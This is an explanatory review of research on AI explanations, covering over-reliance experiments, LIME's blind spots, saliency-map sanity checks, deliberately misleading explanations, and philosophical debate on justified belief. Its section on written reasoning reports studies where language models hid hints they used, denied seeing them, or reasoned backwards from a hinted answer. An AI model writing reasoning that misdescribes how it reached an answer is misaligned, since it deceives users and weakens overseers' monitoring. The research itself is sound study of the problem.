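Haag measured the share of decisions that people got right. As in the officer's case, where the AI was right most of the time, people could have raised that share a little by accepting more of its advice indiscriminately. Five of the 68 results in the comparison with AI advice alone accounted for most of the variation between studies, so some explanations may work much better, or much worse, than the typical one.

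### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Explanations might have little effect on average because they help people in one way and mislead them in another. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The model was 98% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. This meant that people could not become more accurate by accepting more of its advice indiscriminately.

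After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how strongly each rating was linked to the mistake of abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Perceived transparency had a negative direct link to this mistake (−0.255), but it also had two positive indirect links. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent (0.796), and people who thought it more competent made the mistake more often (0.265). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.211. People who found the AI more transparent also held it more responsible (0.664), and people who held it more responsible made the mistake more often (0.327), which gives an indirect link of 0.217. The indirect links add up to 0.428 and outweigh the direct one, so overall, people who found the AI more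 transparent made the mistake more often (0.173).

Responsibility is the less familiar link. A loan officer who can see how the model reached its answer may come to regard the decision as the model's and so have less reason to check it.

Perceived transparency was also linked to people correcting their own mistakes by following the AI, and this link had almost the same overall strength, at 0.174. People who found the AI transparent switched to its answers more often whether it was right or wrong, like the officer in the calculation.

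The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than these precise figures suggest. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign perceived transparency, trust or a sense of responsibility. They measured all three after the task, when people who had followed the AI throughout might well describe it as clear and competent. The link between perceived transparency and being misled is also negative only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant. Without those controls, the correlation is positive, at 0.139. The correlation between receiving explanations and being misled is 0.105, which could be chance with 200 people. The experiment makes it plausible that explanations can both help and harm people's judgment, but it does not show that they did more harm than good.

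### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Medicine is a harder test because the users are experts and a mistake can injure someone. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell in two, depending on the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved just two physicians.

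The results are mostly about what clinicians said they felt, but two of the ten studies address the quality of their decisions. In one, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept an AI's chemotherapy recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect recommendations. In the other, doctors read chest X-rays with marks showing where to look. The marks improved the diagnoses of internal and emergency medicine physicians but made no significant difference to those of radiologists. The improvement came from correct advice, so it is not evidence that the marks would help doctors notice incorrect advice.

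*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In a randomised trial across 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients unaided and six with advice from an AI, which the researchers had deliberately biased for three of the six. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

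The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps showed that the AI was responding to irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the advice.

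Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and even that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2).

That interval is wide enough that heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. But even under the most favourable reading, clinicians who saw the explanations did worse with the biased model than with no AI at all. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats explanations as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI open to review by clinicians, but clinicians in this trial saw evidence of faulty reasoning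 and mostly failed to use it.

### When explanations make checking easier

Some explanations reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, which they weigh against the value of getting the answer right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the AI much easier than doing the task alone. Explanations in earlier experiments rarely did this. For example, when the task is to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's reasons takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

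In five studies with 731 people, most participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and that path passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

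In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong recommendations and found the correct exit more often. Following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

The researchers then changed how hard the explanation was to use. Participants who received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people who had no explanation. Another group saw the path coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong recommendation, but the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong recommendations. People also accepted fewer wrong recommendations when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

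The comparison between highlighted paths and written directions is the most valuable part of this research. Both describe a route through the same maze, so the effort of checking is a better explanation for the difference in results than the type or amount of information. That effort may also be why a heatmap fails, since the clinician has to work out what the colours mean, and then whether that part of the X-ray should matter, while still making the diagnosis.

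But the mazes made mistakes unusually easy to spot, because every wrong recommendation came with a path that visibly ran through a wall. A credit model's explanation can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong. The three factors in the bank's letter would look the same even if the applicant was in fact going to repay.

Researchers have also tried to make people think harder instead of making checking easier. These methods, known as cognitive forcing, include making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing led people to accept less wrong advice but also less correct advice, so they did no better overall than they would have without the AI. Participants also performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive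 influence on appropriate reliance, so the evidence is mixed, but a fall in over-reliance alone doesn't show that people have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached its answer is useful to a developer looking for faults in the model, but it seldom helps someone decide a single case.

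They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Working out whether three colours are enough for a map may take an extremely long search, but anyone can check a coloured map by looking for neighbouring regions of the same colour. When an AI solves problems like these, it does the searching and the person only has to check the result.

In two of their examples, an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers Ulm, and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can verify the answer from that sentence. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive, answers yes, and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. This makes the wrong answer more convincing. The review ends by calling the film terrible, which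 the reader can discover only by reading the rest of it.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. One of these 21 results concerned financial lending, where the explanations showed how important each factor was. In five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, the pair outperformed both even though the explanation did not allow verification, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

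Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they counted written reasons as verifiable in some studies but not in others. Their decisions may therefore partly reflect which explanations worked. The maze studies reduce this concern, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied the effort of checking and predicted the result in advance.

An explanation may also allow only partial verification. If it merely reveals bad reasoning, the person still has to solve the problem from scratch, because the AI's answer may be right anyway. For example, if the AI's path through a maze is illegal, a legal path to the same exit might still exist. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to the recommended one proves little, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

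Even a very poor AI can help if people can fully verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%, but the AI's explanations let both people tell perfectly which of its answers are correct. They accept those and sort the other images themselves. Avery gets 10% of the images right by accepting the AI's answers, plus 80% of the remaining 90%, for a total of 82%. Blake reaches 55%. By contrast, explanations left the officer worse off with a model that was right 40% of the time.

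Nobody can verify a prediction about loan repayment on the day it is made. Two applicants with identical records may receive the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults. Fok and Weld use this case to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under that definition, a loan officer who accepts both recommendations relies on the model appropriately for one applicant and inappropriately for the other, though he had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge his strategy, and think he should accept the model's recommendation when he can expect it to do better than he would. To do that, he needs to know how often the model is right about applicants like these and how often he is, and an explanation that lists three factors behind the recommendation doesn't include either rate.

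### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, so it is especially important to distinguish explanations that convince a reader from those that help her check the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues, among others, in which explanations made people agree with AI answers more often whether or not the answers were correct. When a problem is difficult and the explanation runs to several paragraphs, a reader may need as much knowledge to check the reasons as to solve the problem.

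*Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes scoring a model's justifications by whether they help people tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This is close to Fok and Weld's criterion, and it differs from the more familiar test of whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. A user could correctly predict that a model will recommend refusing an applicant without knowing whether the applicant should be refused. The paper also shows that rewriting justifications with information from outside the model can raise the score without retraining.

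People do use some clues in the text. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people responded more to whether a language model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct. Looking for contradictions is sensible, since two contradictory answers cannot both be right, but it won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

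*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining a model's uncertainty may help people notice inconsistencies and so rely less on wrong answers. It also cites studies in which explanations with links to evidence reduced over-reliance, although few people opened the links. In other research it reviews, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model used phrases such as "I'm not sure". Raees and Papangelis, however, list a study in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Expressing doubt can help readers tell good answers from bad if the model does so mainly when it is wrong, but if it hedges about everything, they will just accept fewer answers of both kinds.

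## Can an explanation misdescribe how the output was produced?

A loan officer who reads the three factors in the bank's letter will probably assume they led to the refusal, but he could be wrong. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Most people would accept unstable employment as a reason to refuse a loan, so the explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful because it does not match what produced the output.

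A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, for example when a model relies on the time of day people apply.

### How LIME explains a refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods for producing post-hoc explanations. They called it LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Applied to the bank's refusal, it works like this:

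1. Vary the input. Describe the application by a few on-off switches, such as "high credit use". A switch that is on keeps the applicant's real value, and one that is off replaces it with an ordinary value. Create thousands of variants by turning switches off at random.
2. Query the model. Record its output for each variant.
3. Weight nearby cases. The more a variant resembles the real application, the more it counts.
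4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the switches, to those outputs.
5. Read off the coefficients. The largest ones become the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for a variant z, and g(z′) is the simple model's output for the same variant, with z′ listing its switches. L adds up the squared differences between the two outputs. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the real application and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues implement it as a fixed limit on the number of coefficients.

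An explanation with a small L fits well locally but can still omit the real cause. Suppose the bank's model starts with a 10% chance of default and adds 50 points if the application came through a price-comparison website, 12 for high credit use, 8 for a recent move and 5 for a missed payment. All four apply to the woman, so her estimate is 85%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. The bank thinks customers would find it strange to see the website mentioned, so it gives LIME switches for only the other three factors. Every variant that LIME creates therefore still comes through the website.

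| Variant of her application | Model's estimate of default |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85% |
| Ordinary credit use | 73% |
| No recent move | 77% |
| No missed payment | 80% |
| All three changed | 60% |

LIME fits the simple model 60 + 12 + 8 + 5, which reproduces every estimate exactly, so L is zero. The bank's letter lists the three factors in order of size. Yet if none of the three applied, she would still be at 60% and the bank would still refuse her. If she had applied directly, she would be at 35% and have her loan. The website's 50 points are in the constant that all the variants share, which a list of factors leaves out.

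Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which an explanation made of image patches cannot capture. They also warn that a model may be too irregular for a weighted sum to fit, even among inputs similar to the one being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user, but this would not reveal the problem in the bank's case, where the fit would be perfect.

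Chance also affects the explanation, because LIME generates its variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust" to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Martens and colleagues describe the same weakness in SHAP, another popular attribution method. Its approximate version can produce different sets of important features for the same applicant when run twice with different random seeds.

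LIME can also be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten features per case, so that they knew which features it should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them on average. In another test, LIME exposed a fault in a model that sorted online messages into Christian and atheist ones. The model was right 94% of the time in its original test, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57.3% of the time.

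### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

The heatmaps that failed to protect clinicians from a biased model are a type of saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for such maps. In the first, they replaced what a network had learned with random numbers, layer by layer. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

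Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however badly Adebayo and colleagues damaged the network, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. In maps from some of the remaining methods, a bird's outline was still visible after many layers had been made random. Anyone judging by eye could have taken such a map for a sensible explanation, even though it no longer separated evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

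*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when tested on specially built images of two objects, where the researchers knew which object determined the label. A method that failed in 2018 may therefore still suit some uses, but the failures show that a map can look right for reasons unconnected with the model. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that the correct map is generally unknown.

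### Leaving out the real reason

Developers often judge a post-hoc explanation by its fidelity, meaning how often its predictions agree with the model's. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misdescribe the model. Their proof uses two features that always occur together. Suppose that every applicant who came through the comparison website had also recently moved, and nobody else had. A model that refuses people because of the website would then agree on every applicant with an explanation that wrongly attributes the refusals to the move. Features in real data rarely match so perfectly, but they show that the same problem can arise when features match closely.

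They then tested how such explanations affect trust. They built a model to advise judges on bail and deliberately based it on race and gender. They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
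| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is too large to dismiss. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity barely differed between the three explanations, so it cannot account for the difference in trust. Trust depended on whether the students saw race and gender on the page. A company that wants to hide how its model works can falsify its explanations.

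An explanation can be unfaithful even when the company knows the true reason. The Royal Society's briefing cites a study of Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button on advertisements, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018). The researchers bought advertisements themselves, so they knew whom they had asked Facebook to target. In 79 tests they targeted users by two or three attributes at once, such as particular interests, but the explanations never showed more than one. When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook always showed the most common one, which reveals least about why the advertiser chose that user.

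Andreou and colleagues specified no location in 65 of their tests, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in the user's location. They do not think Facebook did this on purpose. The Royal Society slightly overstates their result when it calls the explanations "consistently misleading". Andreou and colleagues call them "often incomplete and sometimes misleading", and use "misleading" only for the invented locations. The study's 35 users were mostly the researchers' colleagues and relatives, but the small sample matters less here because one counterexample is enough to show that explanations are not always complete.

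Facebook had a record of each advertiser's choices and decided how much of it to display, so an opaque model was not what prevented a fuller explanation. A bank with a perfectly interpretable model could also leave reasons out of a letter explaining its decision.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This often improves the answer. But the model generates the reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and it is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model got there.

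*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can misdescribe how it produced its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models produced detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

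In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The table gives each model's rate, rounded to whole percentages, according to two automated judges. The first was another language model, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for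 keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, first judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
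| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

A model's size had little to do with its acknowledgement rate. The choice of judge affected the rate a lot, so these percentages are not fixed properties of the models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 39% in the earlier study and 75% or 95% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

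The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. The last figure may be too low, because models sometimes change an answer just because the prompt has changed, and Young's method attributes every accidental switch to the hinted answer to the hint. These accidental switches distort the rate most when a hint causes few switches, and this hint caused the fewest of the five that Young expressed in words.

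Most users read the answer and not the reasoning before it. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the cause may simply be that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has no room to mention the hint. Either way, a person who saw only the answer would usually not have learned what caused it.

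Other work suggests that explanations can misdescribe how a model reached its answer, as well as omit hints it used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models said they saw no hint in the question while using it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers who measured activity inside networks found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network used something like a memorized table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

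*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to the tests with hints, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem. By their definition, a faithful explanation needs to include only the causally important factors. But a hint that changed the answer was presumably important, so omitting it still makes the explanation incomplete. They also recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models, since an incomplete record can still reveal a fault.

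Problems arise when people treat a chain of thought as a complete record of how a model produced its output. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 research papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Building a model that needs no explanation

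In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin proposes a more radical solution, which is that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasons that an explanation matching everything the black box computes would be the black box itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The paper that introduced LIME had already conceded much of this point, saying that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model. When the model is a short list of rules, the officer reads the model itself. In the bail experiment, nine in ten of the students who saw the actual rules rejected the model, which supports Rudin's argument.

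Critics reply that simple models are less accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that complex models typically perform better and are therefore preferable in many situations. Rudin says that simplicity need not reduce accuracy, especially where the data consist of meaningful columns, as a bank's records do. The Royal Society's briefing says that models simple enough to follow cannot draw as much from vast amounts of data as deep learning can, but that the difference can be small for some structured problems, and that well-understood simpler methods often perform as well as black boxes.

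The disagreement is partly about different tasks, and for any one task it can be tested. The bank could build both kinds of model and compare them on the same applicants. If the rule list does as well, choosing the black box would mean giving up a faithful explanation for no benefit. Rudin's advice is much harder to follow for a system that writes prose, since nobody has a short list of rules that can do that.

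Some systems are partly interpretable. The Royal Society describes one that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital built to detect disease in retinal scans. A first network turns the scan into a map of features such as bleeding, and a second makes the diagnosis from that map. A doctor who inspects the map sees the second network's input. The doctor can't see how the first network produced the map, but can compare it with the scan.

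### Testing explanations and looking inside the network

If developers keep the black box, they can test its explanations by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the output changes. One query would be enough to test the loan letter. With all three factors replaced by ordinary values, the estimate is still 60% and the answer is still no, so the letter leaves out something decisive.

Researchers do the same with written reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether its answer changed. The reasoning affected the answer more on some tasks than on others. In another method, the model translates a question into program code, which is then run to produce the answer, so the answer does come from the written steps. This works only for problems that can be written as code, and the translation may be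 wrong. Young also cites research in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

A more direct approach is to explain an output in terms of the network's own parts, as in the study of addition. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. According to Barez and colleagues, only this kind of inspection can detect a hidden shortcut when the written reasoning is coherent.

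Such methods don't rely on the model's own account of its reasoning. But a loan officer could not use a full record of a network's activity, so somebody would have to shorten it and choose what to leave out, as Facebook did.

### A bad reason, accurately reported

Even a completely faithful explanation does not improve the model it describes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model. After LIME faithfully highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The explanation helped the students because they already knew that snow in the background does not make an animal a wolf.

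A loan officer may not have that advantage. Suppose the bank corrects its letter to say, accurately, that the model refused the woman mainly because she applied through a comparison website. Whether that is a good reason depends on how often people who apply that way fail to repay, and the officer cannot learn this from the explanation, however accurate it is.

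## Can an AI output deserve belief without an explanation?

Suppose a bank tests its lending model by lending to every applicant for a year, whatever the model recommends, and nearly all the people it marked as bad risks default. A loan officer who knows this result, but nothing about how the model works, arguably has better grounds for believing the next bad-risk rating than a colleague who has an accurate explanation but no results. Philosophers disagree about whether results alone are enough to justify a belief, which means making it reasonable rather than a lucky guess.

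### Two definitions of a justified belief

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines two rival views. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output when somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reason to believe that the algorithm really reached it that way. Durán counts LIME among the methods that try to show this. The bank's letter fails on this view because the officer has no reason to think that its three factors produced the refusal.

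Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and Durán counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand, even if it is not perfectly correct. The algorithm's makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators", the methods, tests and practices that give grounds for calling it reliable.

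The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the retina. The two views resemble intrinsic and extrinsic trust, but they concern belief rather than the willingness to depend on something.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, first developed computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could follow. To justify a result by its steps, a person would need access to all of them and enough time to check them. Somebody who understands a processor's circuits could do this for a program that prints two words, but nobody could do it for a climate simulation. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing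 any large simulation, so Durán and Formanek drop the requirement. A supporter of transparency could reply that a good summary of the steps is enough, but then somebody would have to show that the summary is faithful.

Durán defines an algorithm's reliability as a tendency to be usually right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so he looks for signs of it, which he sorts into three types.

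- Technical performance covers how well people built and tested the algorithm. For example, developers can compare a system's forecasts of a disease with the records of earlier patients. Failures count too: Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested its software too little.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how far the algorithm draws on established science. The company BenevolentAI built a system that searches known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.
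- The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and further testing by other people. After the suggestion of baricitinib, other researchers warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team behind the suggestion largely accepted this, and the debate helped to settle which patients the drug might suit.

### Recognising criminals from photographs

Durán's main example is a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces. He uses it to argue that neither seeing a network's inner workings nor a high score justifies believing its outputs.

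*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the 2016 paper that described the network, with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom 730 were wanted or convicted criminals and 1,126 were not. The network's accuracy was 89.51%, compared with 61% for calling every man a non-criminal. Durán misreads the paper, reporting an accuracy of 0.9540 and saying that the network was right about 95% of the time. That figure is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal.

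Wu and Zhang also looked for the features that separated the two groups. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip, the inner corners of their eyes were about 6% closer together, and the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth formed a narrower angle. A police officer could receive these three features as an explanation, much as the loan officer receives his three factors, but he would not learn from them why a curved lip should have anything to do with crime. The only evidence for a connection is that the features sort these photographs well, so citing them in support of the output is circular, as Durán points out.

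Durán's argument against the score is less convincing. He says that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings, and that criminality is a social concept but the network uses none of the research on crime. But defaulting on a loan is also a social concept, defined by contracts and law, and a model can still predict it. Durán holds that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was. Yet if it correctly identified criminals in new photographs of every kind, it would produce true outputs most of the time, which is how he defines reliability.

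A stronger objection is that the score may not have measured how well the network recognized criminals. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that all the criminals' photographs came from the police and all the others from the internet. A network could score well by detecting any consistent difference between the two collections.

Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such errors by assigning the labels at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a real difference between the two groups' faces could explain the original result. The test shows that the network had not just memorised the photographs. But random labels also break the link between a photograph's label and its source, so accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the network had been detecting the source.

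Wu and Zhang also cropped the photographs to the face, evened out the brightness and added visual noise to hide traces of the camera. With the heaviest noise, the network was still right 76.88% of the time, so camera traces are unlikely to explain all of its accuracy. However, most of the non-criminals had posed for the websites of employers such as law firms and estate agents, and Wu and Zhang's own students and colleagues thought typical faces from this group looked more relaxed. Wu and Zhang could not control for social class, and they expected the network to do worse if they had.

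Bowyer and colleagues showed that a classifier can score near 95% without having learned anything about crime. They trained a simple classifier on police mugshots, labelled "criminal", and photographs from the web, labelled "non-criminal". It correctly labelled 95.86% of the photographs they had held back from the same two collections. But it also labelled as criminal 63% of 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. Because the experiment copied the design of a different study, which used mugshots, it does not prove that Wu and Zhang's network worked the same way.

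Looking inside a network can still help to refute its outputs. Bowyer and colleagues expect that an account of how such a classifier reached its conclusions would make no sense, which would ideally alert its developers to the flaw. Durán concedes in a footnote that explanations might show whether a network had ignored scientifically relevant features. The students immediately recognized that snow in the background was a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. A sensible reason would have given them much weaker evidence that the answer was right.

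### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often use treatments without an explanation of why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. *“Just” accuracy?*, which criticises his view, summarises it as the claim that uncertainty pervades medical knowledge and that accuracy supported by evidence matters most.

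Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. If surgeons had demanded evidence of results earlier, many women would have had less drastic operations.

Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar position in a 2021 Lancet article, which Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes. They call for "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, instead of requiring explanations of individual outputs. They compare AI to paracetamol, which numerous randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective even though researchers still disagree about how it works.

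Such validation would probably have revealed the flaw in the face classifiers, since the one that Bowyer and colleagues built failed when tested on photographs from other sources. The mistake was to rely on results from a single pair of photo collections, so the criminal-face case is weaker evidence against relying on results in general than Durán suggests.

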